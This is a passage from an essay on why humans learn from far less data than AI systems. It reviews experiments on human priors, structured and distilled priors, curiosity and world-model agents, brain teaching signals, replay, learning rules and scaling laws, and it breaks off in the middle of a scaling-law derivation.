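Experimenters can't change a person's genome, but they can design a task in which familiar assumptions don't help. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) did this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, using a game where players had to fetch a key and reach a door, without instructions, while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. The researchers redrew the game in several ways without changing its layout or solution, and recruited 120 new players for each version.

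| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace ladders and objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead (spikes look like ice cream) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| No two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
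| Decoy blocks hide the real objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

With every visual cue hidden, people wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. The real slowdown was probably more than elevenfold, because the game was stopped after 30 minutes and so many players gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay.

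The experiment removed both kinds of prior, content and structure. The knowledge that keys open doors is content, and nobody inherited it, since locks are only a few thousand years old. Structure includes the assumptions that a distinct object is worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. Hiding the cues for these general assumptions slowed people down more than hiding what the objects were.

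The experiment doesn't show that evolution supplied the general assumptions, because it measures everything an adult brings to a new game, whether inherited or learned. All the players had spent years looking at objects, and they could have learned as babies that similar things behave similarly.

These priors explain only part of the gap. In a simpler game, people needed about 3,000 key presses to finish the original version and 6,500 when new textures hid what the objects were. A reinforcement-learning program needed about 4 million for either version. The new textures therefore reduced people's advantage from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. If hiding every cue slowed people elevenfold in this game too, they would still be about 120 times as efficient as the program.

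That remainder isn't necessarily due to a better learning procedure. Dubey and colleagues didn't change gravity, and the left arrow key still moved the character left. Players also knew that the game had a goal and that a wall would still be there after their character died. The program began with none of this knowledge. The program was also typical of 2017, and later ones need far less practice.

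### Giving a program the right concepts

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) took the opposite approach and gave a program some of the assumptions people seem to have. The program, EMPA, describes each game in a small language about objects. A description lists the kinds of object and how each moves, specifies what happens when two kinds touch (one might push, destroy or pick up the other), and gives the conditions for winning and losing. EMPA looks for the description that best explains its observations, and plans by simulating the game. If it hasn't yet observed a collision between two kinds of object, it tries to cause one.

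This language makes learning fast because it leaves little to find out. With only ten kinds of object, it can describe over 3.6 × 10<sup>37</sup> games, but about 125 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any one of them, and a single collision can provide several of those answers. A network with a million adjustable parameters starts with far more possibilities and rules them out much more slowly.

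The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. They showed every object as a plain coloured block, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster. Most people still learned each game within about 1,000 moves. The researchers measured efficiency by combining the share of levels a player won with the number of moves it took.

| Result | Games out of 90 |
|---|---|
| EMPA within a factor of ten of people | 79 |
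| Standard deep-learning program over 100 times less efficient than people | 67 |
| The same program over 1,000 times less efficient | 45 |
| The same program over 10,000 times less efficient | 22 |

EMPA's prior is almost entirely structural. It includes the assumptions that the world contains objects, that objects affect one another by contact, and that some events end the game. The researchers gave every game description the same prior probability, so the prior doesn't favor any particular game. The language for these descriptions is small enough that a genome could easily hold it. On these games, a few such assumptions improve learning efficiency by a factor of a hundred to many thousands, more than any other prior in this section.

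However, the games were written in the same language that EMPA uses to describe them, so the right answer was always among its hypotheses. That isn't guaranteed on real streets or in real conversations. EMPA also received a list of objects and their positions, whereas a person has to find the objects on a screen. The comparison with the deep-learning program also favors EMPA, because that program chooses its early moves largely at random, and people had usually finished a game before it would have stopped doing so. Tsividis and colleagues say they don't consider the deep-learning program a serious account of how people learn.

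The concepts weren't enough by themselves, either. When the researchers replaced its purposeful exploration with mostly random moves, EMPA failed many games outright, about as often as the deep-learning program did. Weakening its planner had a similar effect. An inherited idea of objects would save little data without a way to seek out informative events and use the results to plan.

EMPA, a program with informative priors and fairly ordinary inference, can keep up with people. But its priors are hard to separate from its learning procedure, because its object language determines what it explores and how it plans. A researcher who built all this into a neural network would surely describe the result as a new architecture, so it's hard to conclude from EMPA that people's learning procedure is nothing special. Tsividis and colleagues leave open where people get their version of this knowledge,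 and whether machines could learn it from experience instead of having it built in.

### A prior in the starting weights

Assumptions like EMPA's are hard to build directly into a neural network. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) tried to put some into a network's starting weights. They took these assumptions from an earlier program that learned artificial languages from a handful of examples. Each language was a set of strings that obey a rule, such as "one or more copies of AB". The program gave short rules a higher starting probability than long ones, which in Bayesian statistics is called a prior over rules.

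McCoy and Griffiths used this prior to generate thousands of artificial languages. For each one, they copied a recurrent network (an LSTM), trained the copy on a few strings, and measured its errors on other strings from the same language. They then adjusted the original network so that its next copy would learn better. After 25,000 rounds, the original network's weights were a good starting point for learning any simple artificial language.

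On 56 languages that were new to it, the prepared network learned about as efficiently as the Bayesian program, while an identical network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many examples. Both networks had the same architecture, learning rule and objective, so the entire difference came from the prior in the starting weights. That prior is also a form of structure, a bias toward simple rules built from a few operations such as repetition.

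The benefit almost vanished when McCoy and Griffiths trained both networks on English, using 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children. The prepared network had a perplexity of 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and a perplexity of 20 means the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely next words. The prior helped more when the researchers used a much smaller network and 1/32 of the text, about as much as a toddler hears in two to seven weeks. The prepared network then scored 51.2 and the ordinary one 57.4. The prepared network also handled repeated prepositional phrases better, as in "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen".

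A general preference for simple rules apparently helps a baby in its first weeks of listening, and helps very little by the age of three. A prior closer to the grammar of human languages might help more, as Noam Chomsky's theory would predict, but nobody has written down an innate grammar precisely enough to distil it in the same way.

Even the tenfold gain on artificial languages is in some doubt. In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors..."*, Well and colleagues (2026) argue that McCoy and Griffiths gave the network a favourable starting point rather than a true prior. A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data for as long as it learns. The prepared network only begins near good solutions, and nothing in its objective keeps it there. McCoy and Griffiths stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues continued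 training, the network fitted its few examples more closely, but its errors on new strings grew.

They also tested the network on strings made of some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 such strings, the longest with 16 As, the network correctly predicted the end of strings with up to 38 As but failed on all longer ones. The Bayesian program had learned the rule itself, which works for any length. The original evaluation didn't reveal this failure because it covered only the 25 most common strings, which are short and often appeared in training.

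Well and colleagues are right that the network didn't learn to count, but the prior could still be a model of what people inherit. People don't check sentences by counting to 39, and a brain may well have a favourable starting point without being a proper Bayesian learner. The result does weaken the claim that the network matches the Bayesian program's efficiency, because the network reached the same score but learned the rule less well.

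The prior in the experiment began as a short list of operations, but the network stores it in millions of starting weights. A genome could hold the list but not the weights, so a brain would need to turn the list into weights before birth. It might do so by practising on patterns it generates itself, much as spontaneous activity helps wire a chick's visual system inside the egg.

### Practice on meaningless patterns

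Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, gave language models something like this. They added a stage before pretraining, called pre-pretraining, in which the model sees no language. Its data come from a grid of 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. At every step, a rule supplied by a tiny random network sets each cell's new state based on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. Every training sequence uses a different rule, so the model has to work out the current rule from the steps it has already seen in order to predict how the grid will change.

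The researchers removed the most predictable sequences by keeping only those that a standard file-compression program couldn't shrink by more than half. They trained models on 164 million tokens of these sequences, reset the parts that deal with specific tokens, kept the rest, and then trained the models on ordinary text. These models ended with perplexity 4 to 6 per cent lower than models that skipped the first stage, and reached those models' final perplexity 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. Starting on the grids even worked better than starting on 1.6 billion tokens of web pages, giving 5 per cent lower perplexity.

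This prior contains no facts about the world, so it is almost purely structural. Most of the benefit came from the attention layers, which Lee and colleagues think had learned to track distant dependencies and infer hidden rules. A short computer program can generate the grids, so size would not prevent evolution from finding something similar.

But the improvement may have come from a poor comparison. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeated the experiment with the original set-up and also found a gain, of 5.4 per cent. They then changed the size of the random numbers from which the model's token codes start. Both models improved, but the one without the 164 million tokens of grid training improved more, which closed the gap.

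Shuvaev and colleagues had noticed something similar with their digit network. When they shuffled the weights that their artificial genome produced, the network lost its initial skill but still learned much faster than usual, because the shuffled weights kept a good overall spread. Some of what looks like inherited knowledge in such experiments may just be sensible starting values, which take almost no information to specify.

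Stern and colleagues also tested whether the grids are worth the computing time by giving each method the same number of arithmetic operations and varying the share used for synthetic data. Training only on ordinary text never gave a worse loss than including synthetic data, even when the model had only 100 million tokens of text and had to train on them repeatedly. The models forgot what they had learned from the grids once they began training on text. Mixing the grids in throughout prevented the forgetting but didn't significantly improve their performance on language.

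The one result that survived was that grid training helped models that read only 50 or 100 million tokens, when it was added to a fixed amount of text without reducing the time spent on that text. By a billion tokens the advantage had gone. This resembles the pattern McCoy and Griffiths found in English, and it is the result most relevant to children, who hear tens of millions of words. Lee and colleagues' largest model, which had 3 billion parameters and was trained on 98 billion tokens of text, was bigger than any that Stern and colleagues trained, and its advantage had not faded by the end of training. But Lee and colleagues didn't try other starting values, so it's unclear how much of that advantage would remain if they had.

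Even if the original result is entirely correct, learning 1.6 times faster does little to close a gap of 10,000 times or more. None of the priors that researchers have so far put into neural networks has helped nearly as much as a hand-built language of objects helped EMPA. This could be because evolution contributes little to language learning, or because researchers haven't found the right structure, as defenders of the argument from the brain have always said.

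### What evolution's search cost

If people inherit mostly compact structure, such as rules about which neurons connect and which circuits repeat across the cortex, then they inherit an architecture, because an architecture is fixed structure. Someone who says that evolution did the pretraining, and that people learn quickly because it wired them well, therefore concedes much of the argument they meant to reject. They already accept that a far more efficient design exists, and can only dispute whether researchers can find it and how much effort that would take.

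The concession is only partial, because some inherited structure may not be a better design for learning in general. For example, expecting the world to contain solid objects helps anyone who lives among them, but a network could learn the same expectation from video. If it can do so easily, engineers don't need evolution's version. The transformers that matched newborn chicks at recognising objects from new angles did not have this expectation built in. In such cases the head start is real, but pretraining can replace it, so it is weak evidence for undiscovered architectures.

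Evolution's search for the brain took an enormous amount of computation. Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI timelines at the research funder Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 that the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries performed roughly 10<sup>41</sup> operations, trillions of times more than any AI training run. If researchers had to repeat a search of this size, the brain's existence would be no practical help to them.

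AI researchers almost certainly wouldn't have to repeat evolution's search. Shuvaev and colleagues describe evolution as slow and inefficient, succeeding only because it tries huge numbers of individuals in parallel over hundreds of millions of years. Gradient descent computes a correction for every parameter from each batch of examples, while natural selection acts on one result per animal, the number of its surviving offspring. That number depends as much on parasites and the weather as on how well the animal learned. Selection also favoured efficient learners only when learning increased the number of surviving offspring more than stronger legs or a thicker coat would have.

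Engineers have another advantage over evolution because they can study the brain it produced. Convolutional networks, which greatly reduced the data needed to recognise images, borrowed their design from studies of cells in the visual cortex. But engineers lack a gradient for most choices about architecture, so they usually have to train two designs to compare them, and a design that works in a small network may not work in a large one.

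Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explained in 2012 why we can't safely infer that intelligence is easy to find from the fact that evolution, a blind process, found it. Only planets where evolution succeeded have anyone to ask the question, so we would observe a success here even if almost every other planet had failed. Crows are better evidence about the difficulty, because they solve new problems about as well as many primates do, though their line separated from ours over 300 million years ago, when the common ancestor probably had a much simpler brain. Evolution seems to have reached flexible learning at least twice from that starting point, which suggests that the steps after the split weren't a fluke. Crows aren't evidence about the earlier steps, because they share those with us.

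The small size of the genome also gives only limited reason to expect that we could quickly find what evolution found. Whatever it is fits easily into about 60 megabytes, but even a short design can take a long time to find. A programmer can write a transformer in a few hundred lines of code, but researchers had worked on neural networks for more than sixty years before anyone developed one.

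## Do the brain's goals and practice methods explain its fast learning?

Evolution may have used part of those 60 megabytes to specify the brain's goals. Adam Marblestone suspects that these matter more than architecture. In the interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he told Patel that AI researchers like mathematically simple objectives, such as predicting the next token, and have neglected very specific ones. Patel pointed out that a specific objective might take one line of code. A thousand of these lines would fit easily in a genome too small to hold a trained network's parameters.

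### Innate teaching signals

Marblestone builds on Byrnes's theory, which divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and hippocampus, starts with very little knowledge. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and supplies rewards and other teaching signals. It also has crude senses of its own. For example, the superior colliculus can detect faces and threats before the cortex has learned what they look like.

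Here is how a crude signal could come to govern an abstract idea:

1. A small dark thing skitters towards a child, and the steering subsystem triggers a flinch.
2. A circuit that Byrnes calls a Thought Assessor learns to predict flinches from whatever the cortex was representing a moment earlier.
3. The cortex gradually learns the concept of a spider, including the word. Activity in those neurons often precedes a flinch, so their connections to the Thought Assessor grow stronger.
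4. Eventually the words "there's a spider on your back" are enough to trigger the flinch.

Evolution only had to specify the reflex and the predictor, and neither involves language.

Teaching signals could also speed up learning by pointing a child to the right data. Marblestone's Asterisk essay *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman. The model starts with a detector for one thing making another move. The mover is usually a hand, so the model learns from these events to recognise hands. People tend to look towards hands, which helps the model learn which way a face is looking. A child who can follow an adult's gaze can make a good guess at which object the adult is naming.

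Frequent rewards can greatly reduce the practice a learner needs. Suppose a task requires ten correct choices in a row, with four options for each, and one wrong choice ends the attempt. If the only reward comes at the end, a learner that guesses will succeed about once in a million attempts. If correct choices each earn a reward and the learner remembers them, it needs about 31 attempts to succeed.

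Brains have many specialised teaching signals. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. The hypothalamus also controls thirst, hormones and body temperature, which might be why it needs so many cell types. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to whether a note came closer to the tutor's song, but singing to a mate suppresses this signal. None of these findings measures how much the signals speed up learning.

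*The Trap of the Three Buckets*, a blog post, objects that if curiosity, imitation and shame all count as rewards, the word "reward" no longer explains anything. In its example, a child touches a hot stove. The pain marks the event as important, but the child needs a causal model of heat to extend the lesson to candles and irons.

### Curiosity in Atari games

Curiosity is the innate drive that AI researchers have tested most. To score any points in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders and jump over a skull to reach a key. DeepMind's DQN, the program that made Atari games a standard test, scored zero in this game.

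In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a game-playing program for reaching new screens. One network had random parameters that never changed, and a second learned to predict the first one's output for each screen. The second network's predictions were good for familiar screens and poor for new ones, so the researchers added its prediction error to the program's reward. The program beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge, but it needed about two billion frames, or a year of continuous play.

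In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57, which also used novelty rewards, became the first program to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. It needed nearly 80 billion frames, about 42 years of play. Two years later, a successor needed about 11 weeks of play, 200 times less, mostly because it learned better from the data it collected. The human benchmark comes from a games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. The program that needed 4 million key presses in the experiment by Dubey and colleagues also had a curiosity reward. Curiosity made some very hard games learnable, but it didn't make programs learn them as fast as people do.

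Marblestone's proposal rests on Byrnes's theory, but Byrnes doubts that rewards explain human efficiency. In a comment on his post *We need a field of reward function design*, he writes that people can do many things that language models can't, "but not because of their reward functions". He thinks a quite simple reward would be enough for an AI far more capable than people. In his view, the steering subsystem determines what people want, while the learning subsystem determines how well they learn to get it. In the post, he imagines reversing the reward of the game-playing program AlphaZero, so that it becomes superhuman at losing. But AlphaZero is an easy case for his view, because every board game ends with a result to learn from, whereas Montezuma's Revenge can go on for years without one.

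His stronger argument is that rewards carry little information. In *Is RL involved in sensory processing?*, he compares a reward to a teacher who says only that an essay was bad. Detailed comments would make it much easier for the student to improve. He therefore thinks the brain doesn't use reward to learn how to process what it senses. The basal ganglia, which are central to learning from reward, send signals to the frontal lobe but mostly not to the other lobes, which fits this view.

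An experiment with DreamerV3, a program that learned to play Minecraft, supports the same conclusion. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), its developers stopped one kind of learning signal at a time from shaping the program's internal codes. The program depended mostly on learning to reconstruct what it saw, and much less on predicting rewards.

Marblestone also thinks that any area of cortex may learn to predict any part of its input from any other part, whereas a language model learns only to predict what comes next. The BabyLM winner that learned both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next one used a simple version of this, with modest gains. Marblestone thinks the brain's version may be far more flexible.

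### Practice inside a learned simulator

A program can get much more out of each real experience if it learns a world model and practises inside it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, describe a program that works as follows:

1. The program plays for a while and stores every screen, action and reward.
2. One network compresses each screen into a short list of numbers, called a state. A second network takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward.
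3. Before each move, the program picks several promising actions and uses the second network to imagine what would follow. It spends most of its effort on the actions that look best.
4. A third network learns to choose the action that this search recommended, and a fourth learns to estimate how much reward will follow from a given state.
5. The program repeats the search on old screens using its improved networks. One real moment can therefore teach it something new many times.

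Training minimises a weighted sum of four errors:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{reward}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{policy}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{value}} + \lambda_4 L_{\text{consistency}}$$

The first three compare the program's reward predictions, choices and value estimates with their targets. The last compares the state the program predicted with the state it computed from the actual next screen. The program can calculate this error at every step, even when the score hasn't changed for a long time.

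The search estimates the value of a starting state by adding up imagined rewards for *H* steps and then estimating the rest:

$$\hat V = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t \hat r_t + \gamma^H V(\hat s_H)$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the imagined reward at step *t*, $\hat s_H$ is the last imagined state, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Looking further ahead reduces reliance on the value network but lets the world model's mistakes accumulate over more steps.

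The standard test of fast learning, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so this is a little under two hours of play. As *JEDI* (2026) explains, researchers put the games on a common scale on which 0 is random play and 1 is the human score:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{program's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

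EfficientZero V2 has a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. It beats the human score in 15 of the 26 games. More than a third of the mean comes from two games, Breakout and Demon Attack, so the median is a better measure of typical performance.

| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero V2 | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 | 12.4 |
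| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 1.2 |
| Ms Pacman | 307 | 6,952 | 2,251 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

The program's most embarrassing failure was at Freeway, where the player only has to get a chicken across a road and can do fairly well by always going forward. The program never scored, so it had no reward to learn from. Private Eye, a detective game with long stretches between rewards, is hard for a similar reason, and people also bring useful assumptions about what to look for. Human scores after two hours don't show how quickly people learn at first. In 2017, Pedro Tsividis and colleagues gave novices 15 minutes with several Atari games, and many became competent within that time.

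Progress on this test shows how much training methods can achieve. The next table compares programs given the same two hours.

| Program | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| MuZero | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| DreamerV3 | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| BBF | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero | 1.95 | 1.09 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2.43 | 1.29 |

EfficientZero modifies MuZero but keeps a similar network, and its median score is nearly five times as high. Wang and colleagues attribute its success to the way it supervises its own world model, which is a change of objective. EfficientZero's developers reported that it came close to the performance DQN had reached with 500 times as much play. DQN's network was simpler, so architecture may explain some of the gain, but surely not most of it.

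BBF complicates the case for imagined practice because it learns without planning ahead. It uses a larger network, trains on each stored experience many times, and learns to predict its own future internal codes. A program can therefore get most of the benefit of imagined practice by reusing real experience intensively.

More recent work doesn't always aim for a higher score. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) trained a single model to play all 26 games and scored 1.10, less than half of EfficientZero V2's mean. Learning from so little play takes a lot of computation. According to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), training DreamerV3 on two hours of one game takes about four hours on a gaming graphics card. Training DIAMOND, which generates detailed images, takes about six days.

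### Diamonds from recorded play

Minecraft is a harder test, because collecting a diamond takes a long chain of tasks in a world that differs each time. Experienced players need about 20 minutes on average, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. DreamerV3 learned to do it from scratch within 100 million steps, about 58 days of play. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) then introduced Dreamer 4, which learned from 2,541 hours of other people's recorded play, without practicing in the real game.

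Its training had three phases. First, a transformer learned to predict the next frame of video from the earlier frames and the player's actions. Next, the researchers added outputs that imitated the players' actions and predicted whether a task had succeeded. In the last phase, they froze the transformer and used it to simulate what would happen next from recorded situations. Reinforcement learning then favoured actions that turned out better than expected, with a penalty for straying too far from human behaviour.

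The researchers tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 new worlds, for an hour in each. It made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent of them and found a diamond in 0.7 per cent. A program based on Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained on text and images, made the pickaxe in 11 per cent. VPT, an OpenAI program trained on 270,000 hours of video, rarely got past making sticks. Dreamer 4 did much more with about a hundredth of VPT's data. But Dreamer 4's 2,541 hours of data is equivalent to more than a year of full-time work, and a person who had spent that long on Minecraft would find diamonds far more often than seven times in a thousand hours.

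Another of its results may be more relevant to human learning. Hafner and colleagues gave the model all the video but the players' actions for only 100 hours of it. The model still predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as one trained with all the actions. It had learned how the world works by watching, and needed relatively little data to learn what the controls do. A teenager who has ridden in cars for years and then takes 20 hours of driving lessons may be learning in much the same way.

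However, world models can't fully explain why teenagers learn to drive with so much less practice than software. Waymo and Tesla already train their software inside learned simulators and still use far more driving data than a teenager does.

### Do imagined games count?

Byrnes would count imagined practice as practice, like AlphaZero's 40 million games against itself. A commenter on *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* likewise complains that EfficientZero uses as many frames as older programs and merely simulates most of them. In its robot-control tasks, EfficientZero V2 looks at 32 imagined states before each move, so it has 32 times as much imagined experience as real experience, not counting its later searches of old data.

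The best reply is that brains practise offline too. As a rat runs along a track, cells in its hippocampus fire in sequence, each at its own place. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton found that cells which had fired together during a run tended to fire together again in the sleep that followed. Later studies showed that the hippocampus replays whole sequences, sometimes backwards and sometimes along routes the animal has never taken. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues interrupted the bursts of activity during which replay occurs in sleeping rats, and the rats learned a maze more slowly. Engineers have already borrowed the idea. DeepMind's 2013 Atari program learned by training repeatedly on stored experiences.

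But the brain seems to replay too little to match what these programs do. A burst of replay lasts about a tenth of a second and runs up to 20 times faster than the original events, so it covers at most about two seconds of experience. Even if a burst occurred every second during eight hours of sleep, the night's replay would cover only 16 hours. That would double a person's experience rather than multiply it by 32. Replay could still help more than this comparison suggests if the brain selects the most useful moments to replay.

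Byrnes adds that someone absorbed in a memory stops paying attention to the outside world, so replay replaces new experience. This is fair for daydreaming but not for sleep, when there is little new experience to miss. He also finds it implausible that the brain runs huge amounts of fast, unconscious simulation. EfficientZero V2 needs as little real play as people do, but if he is right, people reach a similar score with far less total practice. Total practice matters more to the question of whether the brain has a better learning procedure.

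### Choosing what to learn

Children also choose much of their own experience, which in theory can reduce the data they need exponentially. Suppose a learner has to find the point on a line where "no" changes to "yes", to within a thousandth of the line's length. It needs on the order of a thousand examples if the points are chosen at random. If it can ask about the midpoint of the remaining interval each time, it needs only ten, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. Branwen remarks in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that such a saving could account for the whole gap.

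The saving depends on being able to ask such useful questions. If the answers are noisy, the learner has to repeat questions and can lose much of the advantage. If only one setting in a million does anything interesting, no first question will halve the possibilities. Children rarely get clean answers, and they can't ask about a concept they haven't formed yet.

Acting also lets a learner distinguish between explanations that it couldn't tell apart by watching. A baby who always sees a lamp come on when a parent enters the room can't tell whether the parent or the switch is responsible, but can find out by pressing the switch.

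Children seem to seek out informative events. In 2015 Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-olds a ball that appeared to pass through a solid wall. The babies then explored it more than a ball that had behaved normally, and tended to bang it against things. Babies who had seen an object appear to float tended to drop it. Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz found in 2007 that preschoolers played longer with a familiar toy if an earlier demonstration had left it unclear which lever did what.

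These studies show where children direct their attention, but don't measure how much data this saves them. The closest measurement comes from a 2008 study of adults. Rui Castro and colleagues gave them a task much like the one with the line, using shapes that gradually changed from one category to another. People who chose their own examples learned faster than people who received random ones, but not as well as a program that chose optimally.

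Branwen says that children exploring a game or a computer seem to act largely at random, and that a careful adult would learn far faster. He is reporting an observation rather than the result of a study, and a child who rewatches a video may learn something different each time. Still, other people choose most of what a young child hears, and children who can barely move often develop normal intelligence, so choosing actions well can't be essential to fast learning. Even these children, though, can choose where to look and, later, what to ask.

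### Is backpropagation worse than the brain's rule?

If neither goals nor practice explains enough, perhaps the brain gets more from each example because it has a better learning rule. Most neuroscientists doubt that it uses backpropagation in the form computers do. In each layer, the rule computes the errors from those of the layer above:

$$\delta_l = \left(W_{l+1}^{\top}\,\delta_{l+1}\right)\odot f'(z_l)$$

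Here $\delta_l$ lists the errors assigned to the units in layer *l*, and $W_{l+1}$ is the table of connection strengths from that layer to the next. The symbol ⊤ means reading the table in reverse, from receiver to sender. The last term measures how strongly each unit's output responds to a small change in its input, and ⊙ means multiplying unit by unit.

A brain would have trouble doing this for several reasons. Synapses carry signals in one direction, so errors would need separate return connections with the same strengths as the forward ones. Each neuron would have to remember its earlier activity until its error arrived, while still processing new input. Learning from a long sequence would require going back through the whole history in reverse.

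Researchers have found ways around each problem, though usually with drawbacks. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues replaced the reversed connections with fixed random ones. The forward connections adapted to make the random feedback useful, and the network learned to recognise handwritten digits almost as well as with backpropagation. But when Sergey Bartunov, Lillicrap and others tried this on ImageNet's photographs two years later, the network labelled only about 7 per cent correctly, compared with 29 per cent for the same network trained with backpropagation. Later methods that learn suitable return connections have come much closer to backpropagation's accuracy.

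Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularise backpropagation in the 1980s, proposed a learning rule in 2022 that needs no backward pass. It trains each layer to respond strongly to real data and weakly to fake data. He reported that it was somewhat slower than backpropagation and didn't generalise quite as well on several small problems.

Some biological learning rules do better than backpropagation under the conditions that brains face. In 2024, Yuhang Song and colleagues reported on networks whose activity first settles into the pattern they should have produced, after which their connections change. These networks learned more efficiently than backpropagation when they saw one example at a time or had little data, and new lessons interfered less with old ones. The networks were small, and the settling takes extra computation, but the result still counts against Branwen's claim that biological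 rules at best match backpropagation.

Hinton has suggested that backpropagation may be a better learning rule than the brain's. Branwen quotes him as saying that GPT-4 may have "a much better learning algorithm than us". Hinton reasoned that GPT-4 knows far more than any one person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain. His argument is about how much knowledge fits into each connection, not how much a learner gets from each example, which is what the argument from the brain concerns. GPT-4 read thousands of times more text than any person, so it isn't surprising that it knows more.

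Backpropagation can store individual facts quickly. Branwen points out that a language model can sometimes memorise whole pages after training on them once, which hardly anyone can do. Any advantage people have must lie in how widely they can apply what they learn. Marblestone thinks the cortex may just run "crappy versions of backprop" through a few layers. If so, the cortex's efficiency would have to come from its objectives, structure or size.

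The brain has at least one fast learning rule. Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues showed in 2017 that a single burst of activity in a mouse's hippocampal cell can make the cell respond to a particular place from then on. Many neuroscientists think that the hippocampus stores events quickly, the cortex learns slowly, and replaying the events transfers what was learned from the hippocampus to the cortex. Language models normally have no similar process for transferring what they learn from a prompt into their parameters.

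### New training methods or new architectures?

Most of these ideas would need only a new training method. Programmers can add a curiosity reward, or let a model choose its next example, without changing the network. Learned simulators can also run on familiar architectures, as Dreamer 4, a transformer, does. Hafner and colleagues measured the effect of each change to Dreamer 4 with a score that is lower for more realistic video. Changing the training objective lowered the score from 875 to 102. Later changes to how the layers share information mainly made the model faster, although representing each frame in more detail also improved the video.

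A memory like the hippocampus would be a change of architecture, because it needs a separate fast store and a route from there into the slower network. Brain-like learning rules would often need new structure as well, such as return connections or loops in which activity can settle. Marblestone's idea that the cortex can predict anything from anything might not need a new architecture, since researchers can train an ordinary transformer to fill in many kinds of blank. But if the brain does it by trying out possible explanations until one fits, copying that process would probably take a different kind of network.

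## Does the brain learn fast because it is large?

If people learn from so few words only because their brains are so large, engineers could close the gap by building larger versions of current models. Patel puts the largest current models at about 5 trillion parameters, a twentieth of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses. The LessWrong essay puts the brain at 150 trillion synapses, 15 times the rumoured 10 trillion parameters of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

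### What the scaling law predicts

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to their losses. It is known as the Chinchilla law, after a model they designed with its help:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters on the right are fitted constants. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, since nobody can predict every word. The second term is the loss from using too small a network, and the third is the loss from training on too little text. A larger network has a smaller second term, so it can reach the same total loss with a larger third term, and therefore with less data.

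Patel used this law to argue that even unlimited parameters would cut the data requirement only about tenfold. His calculation starts from a compute-optimal model, one whose developers chose the size that gives the lowest loss for their computing budget. Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, and for a fixed number of operations the loss is lowest when

$$a\,\frac{A}{N^a} = b\,\frac{B}{D^b}$$

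The size term is then *b*/*a* times the data term. Unlimited parameters would remove the size term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1 + *b*/*a* without raising the loss. Because the data term changes only as the power *b* of the amount of data, the saving in data is larger than that:

$$\text{saving} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

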